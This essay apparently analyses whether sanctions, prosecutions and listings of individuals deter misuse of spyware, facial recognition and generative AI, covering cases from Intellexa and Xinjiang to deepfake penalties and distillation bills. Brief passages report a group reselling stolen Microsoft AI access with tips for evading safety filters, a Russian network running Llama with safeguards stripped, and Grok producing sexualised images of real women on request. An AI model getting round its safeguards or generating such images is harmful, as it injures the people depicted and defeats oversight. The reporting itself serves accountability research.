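In the economics of crime, his choice depends on whether the expected gain exceeded the expected loss. If he could have earned $400,000 a year lawfully (an invented figure), seven years in prison would cost him $2.8 million in pay, and he would also forfeit the $1.3 million. Selling the tools would then be profitable, on average, as long as the chance of being caught was below 1.3 ÷ (1.3 + 2.8), or about 32 per cent. Any value he placed on his liberty would lower that figure. He evidently thought the risk was small, even though Trenchant had learned of a leak and put him in charge of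 investigating it. A heavier sentence would probably not have changed his mind, but a second person checking who copied files might have.

On the day Williams was sentenced, the Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, its founder Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates. Zelenyuk lives in Russia and sells to Russian customers, so, like the ransomware leaders, he has little within American reach. The sanctions should matter more to his suppliers. Williams was already breaking the law by selling stolen goods, but an independent American researcher who finds a flaw legally might have been unsure whether selling it abroad was allowed. Selling it to Operation Zero is now clearly illegal.

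| Case | Main measures | Who bore them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intellexa | Entity List in 2023, asset freezes in 2024, Greek convictions in 2026 | Companies, then the founder, executives and middlemen | Observed activity fell and partly returned, and the Treasury delisted three people |
| NSO Group | Entity List in 2021, WhatsApp judgment in 2025 | The company and its owners | Its value collapsed, and American investors bought it |
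| Operation Zero | Asset freeze in 2026 | The broker, its founder and associates | Too early to judge |
| Peter Williams | Prison sentence in 2026 | One insider | His sales ended |

Williams is the only clear case of incapacitation in the table, and he was stopped by an ordinary prosecution while living within the court's reach. As far as outsiders can verify, no visa ban or asset freeze has yet removed a leading spyware figure from the trade.

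### Whether others stayed out of the trade

General deterrence would keep people from founding spyware firms, investing in them or brokering their sales. Nobody can directly count the people deterred, but a strong deterrent should slow the arrival of newcomers, so the size of the market is a rough substitute.

The Atlantic Council's researchers also maintain *Mythical Beasts*, a database of the spyware market. In September 2024 it covered 435 vendors, investors, suppliers, individuals and other entities in 42 countries. A year later it covered 561 in 46 countries, and the number of American investors had risen from 11 to 31, the most from any country. In the update, the researchers also pointed out that resellers and brokers between vendors and governments make it hard to tell who sold what to whom.

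These figures don't support the idea that sanctions scared people away, but they are a poor test of it. Some of the additions are older firms and investors that the researchers had only recently found. The data run to the end of 2024, less than ten months after the first personal sanctions. The Treasury had sanctioned founders, executives and payment companies, but funds that invest in vendors with better reputations have never faced the same threat.

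Google more recently counted 90 zero-day vulnerabilities that attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but down from 100 in 2023. Security Boulevard's *Spyware Makers Topped Google's List of Zero-Day Exploits* reports that, for the first time, Google attributed more of them to spyware vendors than to state espionage groups. Here too, a change in detection or attribution could explain some of the rise. Yet a shrinking spyware industry would be unlikely to overtake state groups in the year after the US sanctioned seven people.

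American policy has also given vendors a reason to stay in business. An executive order of March 2023 bars federal agencies from using commercial spyware that threatens national security or that foreign governments have misused. Vendors that pass this test can still hope for American customers and investment. In 2025, software from the Israeli vendor Paragon turned up on the phones of Italian activists, and the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, revived a $2 million contract with the company. Paragon now belongs to a US investment fund.

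Together, these signals give spyware founders a reason to avoid customers who target Americans and to find respectable owners. That may be real deterrence, although it changes whom vendors sell to rather than whether they sell. Vendors can also ignore the signals and operate elsewhere. Recorded Future describes a market splitting along geopolitical lines, with some firms seeking Western approval while others move to regions with weaker oversight.

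### The voluntary guidelines of November 2026

Governments have also tried to set standards for vendors without threatening them. Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to curb the irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools. Its first product, published in 2025, was a code for governments that the process describes as "voluntary and non-binding". On 11 November 2026 the participants completed a second set of guidelines, for industry, and the United States signed on.

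*Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* (Starks, 2026) describes guidelines based on compliance with laws and norms, due diligence, risk management and monitoring. They recommend obeying export controls, assessing risks, restricting access with technical controls such as encryption, and continuously checking who can use a product.

Access Now had pressed for stronger rules, including mandatory kill switches that would let a vendor disable its spyware if a customer misused it. The Intellexa video suggests such control is technically possible, since the vendor's staff could already open customers' systems remotely. But this control may not be reliable. Recorded Future notes that a customer of another vendor, Memento Labs, reportedly kept using products the firm was supposed to have withdrawn. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human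 Rights Centre wants governments to replace voluntary guidance with enforceable law and attach binding conditions to their own purchases.

The guidelines alone give a vendor like Intellexa no reason to change, because it loses nothing by ignoring them. They could still make personal penalties fairer and more predictable. If the Treasury or a court treated them as the standard of care, executives could keep records of the checks they made, and governments could point to any they skipped. No participating government has announced that it will tie penalties to the guidelines.

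Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that countries are taking their own steps but have no clear way to track or report them. The next item on the agenda is how to put the code and the guidelines into practice.

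## Evidence from surveillance and facial recognition

Spyware vendors usually sell to foreign governments, whose agencies then hack selected phones. Suppliers of facial recognition and police databases help monitor whole populations, often for their own state. Western governments have penalised officials who ordered such surveillance and companies that supplied it, but rarely the companies' executives.

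### How police in Xinjiang chose whom to detain

Xinjiang, in western China, is home to the Uyghurs and other mostly Muslim minorities. Police there use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a system that combines data from checkpoints, facial-recognition cameras, phones and home visits to flag people for officers to investigate.

Human Rights Watch researchers obtained the police's phone app for *China's Algorithms of Repression* and had a Berlin security firm reverse engineer it. Officers use it to record details as small as the colour of a person's car. The platform flags people who use more electricity than normal, carry a phone registered to someone else or leave their home area without permission. The app treats 51 network tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious.

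According to leaked police bulletins reported by ICIJ, the platform flagged 24,412 people in one week of June 2017. Officers sent 15,683 of them to internment camps and formally arrested another 706, so about two-thirds of those flagged were detained. China's government called the documents fabricated.

A subsidiary of CETC, a state-owned military contractor, developed and supplied the platform, and the regional police force deployed it. The police answered to Chen Quanguo, the Communist Party secretary of Xinjiang, and Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, who approved the manual for running the camps.

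### Eight companies on the Entity List

In October 2019 the US Commerce Department put 20 Xinjiang police bodies and eight technology companies on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial-recognition companies SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, and three others. Officials would by default refuse licences to export most US-controlled items to those listed. The eight companies did not include the CETC subsidiary that supplied the police platform.

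John Honovich, the founder of the surveillance research firm IPVM, predicted that the US blacklist would have a "devastating" impact on Hikvision and Dahua because both relied on American suppliers such as Intel and Nvidia, according to the Oman Observer's *US widens blacklist to include China's top AI startups*. TechNode's *China closes ranks as AI firms join Huawei on US blacklist* (2019) reports that a Communist Party newspaper predicted "little effect". Feng and Xue (2020), in *China's AI unicorns aim to reduce reliance on government surveillance business*, reported that the blacklist had disrupted supplies to SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu less than feared, and that the saturation of the Chinese market for surveillance cameras was a bigger problem.

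Hikvision has grown since then. Its revenue was about 50 billion yuan in 2019, nearly 30 per cent of it from abroad. In 2025 its revenue was 92.5 billion yuan (Hikvision 2026), and International Security Journal's *Hikvision releases its latest financial results* puts the overseas share at 29.4 per cent. Its foreign sales therefore rose from roughly 15 billion to 27 billion yuan while it was on the list.

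Most listed Chinese companies did much worse. Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026), in *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, used financial data from 2012 to 2024 to compare changes at companies after they were listed with changes at unlisted companies over the same period. They estimate that a listing cut revenue by 58 per cent, staff by 33 per cent and assets by 36 per cent. It had no significant effect on solvency, so listed companies shrank but rarely closed. The data do not track business moved to new affiliates, so these estimates may overstate the losses.

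The average revenue loss of 58 per cent is a poor estimate for Hikvision. If the listing had reduced its revenue by that much, its 2025 revenue would otherwise have been about 220 billion yuan, more than four times its 2019 figure, which is hard to believe. Huang Fanghong, a senior vice president, told investors in October 2019 that the home market remained a rich source of revenue, and a company with such a market probably loses less from a listing than most.

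SenseTime did move away from surveillance. Biometric Update's *Dahua distances itself from Xinjiang biometric surveillance by cancelling contracts* reports that SenseTime's revenue from smart-city projects fell by more than half in the first half of 2023. Lin's *SenseTime narrows losses in 2025 as generative AI drives growth* reports that generative AI brought in over 70 per cent of the company's revenue by 2025. The listing may have encouraged the move, but a saturated camera market and a boom in chatbots would have done so too. SenseTime still leads China's market for AI that analyses images and video, according to its own announcement in May (SenseTime, 2026).

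### Leaving Xinjiang

Revenue does not measure whether a company stopped helping the police. In the months after the listing, Hikvision advertised jobs, closed to Uyghurs, at a paramilitary base in Xinjiang. It deleted the advertisements when IPVM asked about them. It then removed evidence of its research centre in the region from the internet, according to IPVM's *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities*. In August 2023 it was still selling cameras that could pick out Uyghurs, as The China Project's *Hikvision still sells Uyghur-tracking surveillance cameras, and they use NVIDIA chips* (2023) reported.

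Hikvision ended some of its contracts only after the US government took the narrower step of blacklisting specific subsidiaries. In March 2023 the Commerce Department added five Hikvision subsidiaries in Xinjiang to its trade blacklist and confirmed that it could list companies to protect human rights, according to Wang's *US adds Hikvision subsidiaries from Xinjiang to its trade blacklist*. In December 2024 Hikvision announced that those subsidiaries had ended their contracts with five local governments, Reuters (2024) reported. Dahua left five projects in the region the same month without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *China's Dahua Technology to exit projects in Xinjiang*.

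The exits came more than five years after the first listing and 21 months after the second. Hikvision left early, since its contracts dated from 2017 and had a planned maintenance period of ten years or more. But the police had already had the equipment for years, and ending a maintenance contract would not in itself remove it. Biometric Update suggests that Dahua may have left to protect its expansion in Latin America.

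Hikvision gained little from giving up contracts in Xinjiang. In 2025 Canada ordered the company to close its Canadian business on national security grounds. Hikvision said the decision "appears to be driven by the parent company's country of origin", according to GDN Online. Canada may have had security reasons that had nothing to do with Xinjiang, but a company that expects penalties because it is Chinese has less reason to give up a contract.

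None of these measures named an executive, though the unnamed targets of the US visa restrictions of July 2020 may have included some. Executives might have been easier to deter than their companies. SenseTime's founder, Tang Xiao'ou, had a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Yitu's co-founder Zhu Long had one from the University of California, Los Angeles. A public ban could have cut executives like them off from former colleagues, conferences and investors in America.

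### Sanctions on Xinjiang's officials

In July 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned Chen, Zhu, the Xinjiang police force and its current and former chiefs, Wang Mingshan and Huo Liujun, under the Magnitsky order. Human Rights First (2020) reports that the government also used section 7031(c), the public entry ban for foreign officials. Three weeks later the Treasury sanctioned the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps and two men who had led it, according to U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials Pursuant to Global Magnitsky Human Rights* (2020). The Corps is a paramilitary organisation that runs farms, factories and towns.

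The Treasury's case against the police chiefs relied partly on the platform. *Treasury Sanctions Chinese Entity and Officials Pursuant to Global Magnitsky Human Rights* describes the platform as AI-assisted and repeats press reports that the technology looked only for Uyghurs, based on their appearance. Human Rights Watch examined the app and found that the platform collected data on everyone in Xinjiang and that most of its criteria did not mention ethnicity or religion. The difference does not weaken the evidence of mass detention, but a court would probably have asked the Treasury which description was right.

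On 22 March 2021 the EU, Britain and Canada joined the United States in imposing sanctions. They listed Zhu, Wang Mingshan, Wang Junzheng of the Production and Construction Corps and Chen Mingguo, the new police chief, as well as the Corps's police bureau. The US government added Wang Junzheng and Chen Mingguo, whom it had not yet listed. The law firm Willkie (2021) describes the aim as disrupting the officials' access to the international financial system. The EU left out Chen Quanguo, the most senior of the officials.

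Sanctions did not stop the party from promoting Wang Junzheng to run Tibet seven months later. Chen Quanguo left Xinjiang in December 2021 and lost his seat on the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, in October 2022. He was 66, slightly below the customary retirement age. The party gave no reason, so the sanctions may have hurt him, but Wang's promotion makes that less likely.

There is also no good evidence that the sanctions changed how officials treated Uyghurs. The regional government said in December 2019 that everyone in the camps had "graduated", seven months before the Treasury listed anyone, and courts had sent many other Uyghurs to prison. The US government evidently thinks the abuses are continuing. In July 2026 it added 43 companies to its list of businesses tied to forced labour by Uyghurs and other minorities, bringing the total to 187 (ChinaTechNews, *US bars imports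 from 43 more companies over China's alleged forced labor*, 2026).

Xinjiang's officials had much more to fear from Beijing than from Washington. Human Rights Watch found that the police app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, so that superiors can monitor them too. Leaked party documents published in 2019 describe how the party detained and prosecuted Wang Yongzhi, who ran a county in southern Xinjiang, for releasing more than 7,000 detainees. Taking part in the repression helped county officials stay out of prison, and few foreign penalties could outweigh that.

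### Beijing's reply

China retaliated against individuals as well. In July 2020 it sanctioned four American politicians and officials, including Marco Rubio, then a senator. In March 2021, within hours of the EU's announcement, it sanctioned ten Europeans, five of them members of the European Parliament, and four organisations. It sanctioned British and Canadian politicians over the following days.

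The sanctioned politicians had little to lose in China and went on criticising it. One of them, Marco Rubio, is now US Secretary of State. The sanctions also led the European Parliament to stop work on ratifying an investment agreement that China wanted. China lifted its sanctions on members of the Parliament in 2025.

Scholars were more exposed. Joanne Smith Finley of Newcastle University, who studies the Uyghurs, was also on China's list, and a ban on entering China keeps her out of the region she studies. A younger researcher who has not yet done fieldwork there would have good reason to choose another subject.

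### Moscow's cameras

Moscow has one of the world's largest networks of facial-recognition cameras. According to the EU regulation on EUR-Lex, the city's police used it against journalists and activists who had protested in support of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny or against the invasion of Ukraine. They also used it to track down men avoiding the draft.

In July 2023 the EU sanctioned 12 people and five organisations in Russia. The Russian state news agency TASS listed the organisations as Moscow's police directorate, the city's information technology department and the companies NtechLab, Tevian and Electronic Moscow. The department develops the facial recognition system and passes its data to the police (Official Journal of the European Union, 2023). The people were a deputy mayor, the police chief, the head of the department and nine prison system employees, some of whom worked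 at the penal colony that held Navalny.

The EU listed three technology companies but none of their employees. NtechLab's founders, Artem Kukharenko and Alexander Kabakov, had already left the company, so the sanctions cannot explain their departure. The sanctions might have influenced an employee who was thinking of leaving, but engineers could see that the EU had frozen the company's assets and had not sanctioned its staff.

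Moscow kept using the system. In early March 2024, about seven months after the listing, police used camera footage to find and detain people who had gone to mourn Navalny. The city owned the system and was its main customer, and it could pay Russian suppliers in roubles.

The EU has continued to sanction technology companies, adding the social network VKontakte in July 2026 along with a subsidiary that developed Max, an app preinstalled on every mobile device sold in Russia. The EU says that Russia's security service, the FSB, supervised the app's development and that the authorities use it to repress critics of the war, according to Reuters' *EU imposes sanctions on Russians over human rights and cybercrime* (2026). Like NtechLab, VKontakte earns most of its money in Russia.

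### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

The American company Clearview AI built a facial-recognition database from photos it collected on the internet and sells access mainly to law enforcement. European regulators have fined it about €100 million in total since 2021 for collecting Europeans' faces without a legal basis. Clearview ignored the fines and carried on, according to PPC Land's *Criminal charges filed against Clearview AI after regulatory fines fail*. It has no office in the EU, so regulators there have nothing to seize and the company can expect to pay nothing.

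The Dutch regulator imposed the largest of these fines, €30.5 million, in September 2024. It also warned Clearview's directors, without penalizing them, that it would look into whether they were personally liable, reasoning that they knew of the violations, had the power to stop them and did not.

On 28 October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* explains that EU data protection law lets member states create criminal penalties, and that Austria has done so in section 63 of its Data Protection Act. Executives could face prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). Only prosecutors can bring charges, so the headlines that described noyb's complaint as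 criminal charges were wrong. Until prosecutors do so, the managers face little more than legal fees from the complaint.

A conviction would matter more than another fine, which the managers could leave unpaid, because they would risk arrest whenever they visited an EU country. If a manager would pay €200,000 to be able to travel in Europe for the rest of their life, a 10 per cent chance of conviction is an expected loss of €20,000. That is unlikely to stop someone whose customers are American police forces. The same risk would be a stronger deterrent to a manager with family in Vienna.

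American courts have had more success with Clearview. In 2022 the company settled an Illinois lawsuit by agreeing to stop selling its database to most private companies in the United States. The settlement worked without penalising any executive because a court in the company's own country could enforce it.

### Sandvine leaves 32 countries

Sandvine, a Canadian company, makes equipment that inspects and sorts internet traffic. A government can use it to monitor or block what a whole country reads, though it doesn't recognise faces. The Commerce Department put Sandvine on the Entity List in February 2024 because Egypt had used its products to censor news and human rights activists, according to Law360. The Citizen Lab had also linked a Sandvine device to an attempt to infect an Egyptian politician's phone with Predator spyware.

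Sandvine hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to work out what it should change and to argue its case to officials. It also got new owners and leaders. By October it had left 32 countries that the US government considered undemocratic and planned to leave 24 more. Law360 reported that it decided to leave Egypt. Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes monitoring for misuse, a human rights subcommittee of the board, and a new ethics committee that vets business decisions. Sandvine (2024) said it would sell only in democracies in future.

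The Commerce Department removed Sandvine from the Entity List on 21 October 2024, eight months after adding it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Removes Sandvine from Entity List Following Significant Corporate Reforms* (2024). The committee that runs the list can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove one, so Sandvine had to satisfy the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. CNBC Africa's *US removes Sandvine from trade restriction list after corporate reforms* reports that Matthew Borman, a Commerce official, called the case a clear example of how the list can shape corporate behaviour.

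Sandvine's listing changed a company's conduct faster than any other listing in this section, and the government did not have to sanction anyone by name. The government also explained what Sandvine had done to get off the list, so the next company can copy those steps. The Treasury gave no such explanation for the three people it sanctioned over Predator and later removed from its list.

The government took Sandvine (now AppLogic Networks) off the list when the company had left just over half of the 56 countries, giving up its strongest means of making sure the company left the rest. In *Proceed with caution*, Access Now welcomed the reforms but doubted that they would last, and urged the government not to remove companies too early.

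### Western exposure

| Target | Who was penalised | What they had within reach | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hikvision, 2019 and 2023 | The company and five subsidiaries | American components | Sales grew, and it left five Xinjiang contracts in 2024 |
| Xinjiang leadership, 2020 and 2021 | Named officials and three state bodies | Very little | The party promoted one official and later dropped another from the Politburo |
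| Moscow's system, 2023 | City officials and three suppliers | Very little | Police kept using the cameras |
| Clearview AI, since 2021 | The company | Nothing in the EU | It did not pay the fines |
| Sandvine, 2024 | The company | American suppliers, an office in Texas | It left 32 countries and got off the list |

Clearview and Sandvine are both Western companies, so a target's ties to the West matter less than its ties to the government that punishes it. Clearview's managers live in the United States, where police forces buy their product, but the penalties came from Europe. Sandvine depended on the country that listed it, and the customers it had to give up were foreign governments. Hikvision was in between because it needed American chips but earned most of its money in China. It gave up five contracts and kept its other government business.

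Foreign sanctions gave officials in Xinjiang and Moscow little reason to disobey the states that paid and promoted them. Senior engineers at the companies that supplied those states may have been easier to influence, because they could have earned a good living elsewhere. NtechLab's founders left the company without being sanctioned. Governments have not yet tried naming the engineers who stayed.

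## Individuals pursued for misusing AI

One person can do serious harm with generative AI from a web browser, whereas facial recognition and spyware need a company to build them and usually a state to buy them. Regulators, police forces and technology companies have begun to name and pursue individuals who misuse generative AI. The cases so far involve sexual deepfakes, stolen access to AI models, election disinformation and the theft of trade secrets. French prosecutors have also pursued the heads of two large platforms.

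### "Get an arrest warrant"

Between November 2022 and May 2023, Anthony Rotondo posted 12 fake sexual videos of six Australian residents on MrDeepFakes, a website devoted to such material. The Federal Court of Australia's *eSafety Commissioner v Rotondo (No 4)* (2025) describes how he found a picture of each person online, uploaded it to a web page that produced nude or semi-nude images, and saved the result.

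All six people, or someone acting for them, complained to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. On 5 May 2023 her office emailed Rotondo a notice ordering him to remove some of the videos. He replied the same evening that he did not live in Australia and that the notice meant nothing to him, adding, "Get an arrest warrant if you think you are right." He posted another video two days later and five more by the end of the month.

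The Commissioner sued him on 19 October, and eight days later police arrested him in Queensland on criminal charges. In November he gave the regulator the help it needed to get the videos taken down. In September 2025 the court ordered him to pay A$343,500 plus costs. The case was the first to seek a civil penalty under Australia's Online Safety Act.

The judge imposed penalties of A$15,000 for each of the first five videos, A$18,500 for the sixth and A$35,000 for each of the six that he posted after the warning. Offenders who get a notice therefore have good reason to stop, because the next video costs about twice as much. Rotondo ignored that incentive because he thought he was out of reach, but changed his mind within weeks of his arrest.

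McGlynn (2025), in *Prof McGlynn’s Expert Testimony Key to Landmark Deepfake Abuse Case in Australia*, reports that the judge accepted her expert evidence that civil penalties can deter others. But the odds of a penalty are tiny. MrDeepFakes held tens of thousands of videos. If a regulator pursued one uploader in a thousand (an invented figure), a penalty the size of the one in this case, about A$340,000, would cost each uploader about A$340 on average.

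### Operators of "nudify" sites

Acting against companies that make fake nudes from ordinary photographs affects many users at once. In September 2025 the Australian regulator formally warned a British company that ran two of the world's most visited "nudify" sites. The sites had about 100,000 Australian visitors a month, and some people had used them on pictures of schoolchildren, according to eSafety's *Court orders $343,500 penalty for posting deepfakes of Australian women*. The company blocked Australian users that November.

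eSafety did not name the company because it did not want to advertise it. Exposure hurts a banker or a camera maker, but it could bring a nudify site more customers.

San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 such sites in August 2024, and by mid-2025 ten of them had closed or stopped serving Californians. Many of the operators had hidden their identities. MrDeepFakes ran for about seven years before it closed in May 2025, when a service provider dropped it. Journalists did not publicly identify a Canadian pharmacist as a key figure in running it until then.

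The European Union has banned AI "nudification" apps, and the European Commission announced that the ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. Regulators can enforce it against a supplier without finding any users. But the AI Act, which contains the ban, places no duties on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it may not cover a hobbyist who makes nudified images at home. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make publishing such images a crime by June 2027.

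A product ban also works poorly against software that has no supplier to fine. eSafety has warned parents and schools about the spread of open-source nudify apps.

### Stolen access to Microsoft's models

In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia. It accused them of collecting access keys that its customers had accidentally exposed online, using the keys to get into its AI services, and reselling that access with instructions for evading the safety filters. Buyers made fake intimate images of celebrities, among other things. Microsoft calls the group Storm-2139.

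The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Members of the group then speculated in chat channels about who the defendants were and posted personal details of Microsoft's lawyers. Some wrote to the lawyers to blame other members. This distrust began before Microsoft had named anyone, and it resembles what the British government hopes to create among ransomware gangs.

In February 2025 Microsoft named four men, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. The company said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names to protect criminal investigations. An American civil judgment could cost the man in Britain money, but the man in Iran can probably ignore it.

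Microsoft could trace the group because every request for an image passed through its servers. Prosecutors will often depend on AI companies for such evidence, since nobody else has the logs. But the companies choose which cases to bring, and they have a commercial interest in blaming thieves instead of their own security.

### Valery Korovin's server

On 31 December 2024, eight weeks after the presidential election, the US Treasury sanctioned Valery Korovin and the Moscow organisation he directs, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. It accused the centre's staff of writing false stories with generative AI, spreading them through at least 100 websites that imitated news outlets, and manipulating a video to smear a vice-presidential candidate. According to the Treasury, Korovin coordinated funding for this work from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency.

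That October, The Washington Post had described documents, obtained by a European intelligence service, that linked Korovin to the operation. As with the staff of the Social Design Agency, the names came from inside the operation, and nobody could have worked them out from the fake articles alone.

The sanctions do not seem to have stopped the campaign. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign disinformation, found that the network that included Korovin's centre was still active in early 2025, when it targeted Germany's election. Korovin lives in Russia and worked for its government, so he had little to lose in America.

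The Treasury also said that the centre had built a server to run its AI tools, so it did not have to rely on foreign hosting companies that might have blocked it. In 2025 Recorded Future reported that the network was using versions of Meta's Llama, a model that anyone can download, with the safeguards removed. An AI company cannot cut off a propagandist's access to a downloaded model by closing an account.

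### Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential documents about its AI chips and data centres to a personal account. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he was setting up an AI company in China at the time and told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

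The company nearly failed to catch him. According to the indictment, Google's investigators asked him about a suspicious upload in December 2023. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. Three weeks later, Google learned that he had appeared as a chief executive at an investor event in Beijing. It searched its logs again and found earlier uploads, some of them 19 months old.

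In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage convictions in August because that crime requires proof that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Prosecutors had shown that Ding applied to a Chinese government talent programme and promised to help raise the country's computing power to an international level. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that the judge thought this showed only that Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

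On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each theft count carried up to ten years, but the sentencing guidelines suggested at most six months, which the judge considered too little, according to Rosen (2026) in *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales*. Ding's lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement, arguing that Google had suffered no actual loss, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

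Peter Williams, who sold his employer's hacking tools to a Russian broker, got a sentence more than seven times as long as Ding's. The difference makes sense as punishment, because Williams's buyer received the tools, while Ding's lawyers argued that he had never used or sold the files. It makes less sense as deterrence, because people deciding whether to steal think about what they could gain.

Suppose that a year in prison costs an engineer $400,000 in lost pay, and restitution costs another $190,000. If the engineer believes that a start-up built on stolen designs has a 5 per cent chance of making them $20 million, their expected gain is $1 million. Even if they were certain to be punished, the theft would still seem worthwhile unless they valued their liberty and future career in Silicon Valley at more than $410,000. Many people would, which suggests that losing the career may deter more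 than the sentence does.

The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage convictions, and Ding is appealing against his remaining convictions.

### Sanctions on Ding's backers

On 19 October 2026 the State Department sanctioned Ding's company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and four other firms under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. One is MiraclePlus, a start-up incubator that gave Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, and the other three are linked to MiraclePlus, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

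Unlike the prosecutors, the department did not have to prove a link to the Chinese government. A jury had already found that Ding stole the files, so the evidence for listing his company had been tested more thoroughly than the evidence behind most sanctions. The public case against MiraclePlus is weaker, because its investment in Ding's company does not show that it knew about the theft.

OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) targets companies rather than people. It blocks their property and forbids foreign-exchange dealings and bank transfers within US jurisdiction. The sanctions could make other incubators ask where a founder's technology came from, and one cautious investor could stop several dishonest founders. But two of the listed entities are funds that invest in Chinese yuan, so they may need dollars less than most. China's commerce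 ministry called the sanctions "egregious" and promised unspecified measures in response.

### Listing those who copy American models

A rival can also copy an AI model's abilities without stealing any files, by training its own model on the other model's outputs. This is called distillation, and companies often do it with their own models or with permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, including DeepSeek, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Such accounts can help identify a lab, but they provide little evidence of which engineers set them up or who gave the order.

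Two bills in Congress would punish unauthorised distillation. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026, which two Republicans introduced in the House in April, would give the government 180 days to work out who is responsible. The government would then have to publish a list of "specific individuals and entities of concern" and vote on adding the entities to the Entity List. The President could also freeze the assets of those involved, including brokers who sell access through fake accounts. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none, according to *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Washington think tank IAPS. In August senators from both parties introduced the BLADE Act, which would expose foreign entities behind unauthorised distillation and authorise export controls and financial sanctions against them, according to the Office of Senator Bill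 Hagerty (2026).

Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* argues for the House bill. Chinese labs gain a great deal from distillation and lose almost nothing, and American companies cannot change that by improving their defences. The bill would allow asset freezes but not require them, so the government could offer to spare a lab that stopped distilling. That fits the evidence that threatening sanctions works better than imposing them.

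In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado supports the bill but thinks it defines the offence too broadly, because the definition covers anyone who breaks a company's terms of service by using its model's answers to train another model. These terms are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. Maldonado would limit the offence to systematic extraction through fraudulent accounts and protect academic research, open-source development and security testing.

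Her objection matters more for individuals than for large labs. The bill counts any foreigner who carries out such extraction as an "entity of concern", wherever they live. A French graduate student who trained a small model on a chatbot's answers, against the chatbot's terms, could therefore end up on the same public list as a DeepSeek executive, while an American student who did the same could not. Officials would probably ignore the French student, but a careful researcher would have to trust them to do so.

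Maldonado also worries that the list would depend on what AI companies tell the government about their competitors. She wants a public summary of the evidence for each name. The Treasury's unexplained delistings in the Predator case show why that would help.

IAPS thinks the bill should also bar federal agencies from using models made by listed companies and treat distillation as a form of trade-secret theft. The second change would help make it possible to use the law applied to Ding's company against labs.

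Even a well-targeted listing might achieve little against a DeepSeek engineer, who is paid in yuan and may already need Beijing's permission to travel. The account brokers look easier to deter, particularly those outside China who need customers and payment services abroad. Targeting either group would not undo what the labs have already learned. Just Security cites research showing that copied abilities spread to other Chinese developers through published techniques and downloadable models.

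### Pavel Durov and Telegram

French police arrested Pavel Durov, the founder and owner of the messaging service Telegram, when he landed near Paris on 24 August 2024. Judges placed him under formal investigation for alleged offences that included complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions and refusing to give information to the authorities. They set bail at €5 million and barred him from leaving France.

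Most of the case concerns drugs, fraud and child abuse material, but AI abuse was also common on Telegram. In October 2024 the magazine WIRED counted at least 50 Telegram bots that made nude or sexual images of people, with about 4 million monthly users in total.

Less than a month after the judges acted, Telegram announced that it would respond to valid legal requests by giving the authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of users who broke its rules. Its earlier policy had mentioned only terrorism suspects. Telegram reported fulfilling 14 requests from the US government in the first nine months of 2024 and 900 in the whole year, so the rate rose from fewer than two a month to almost 300 in the last quarter.

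Durov played down the change. He said Telegram had been able to disclose such data in most countries for years, and that European authorities had started sending their requests to the right address. This may account for some of the increase in Europe, but it explains the American figures poorly. The timing and size of the change make this one of the strongest cases for putting pressure on individuals. But Durov is unusual because he owns Telegram outright and could change its policy by himself.

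The judges let him travel to Dubai in March 2025 and lifted the remaining travel restrictions that November, while the investigation continued. Telegram's disclosures also make it easier to find other people, including those who run the nudify bots.

### The Paris inquiry into X and Grok

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, whereas Rotondo had posted 12 in six months. No regulator could pursue all the users involved one by one.

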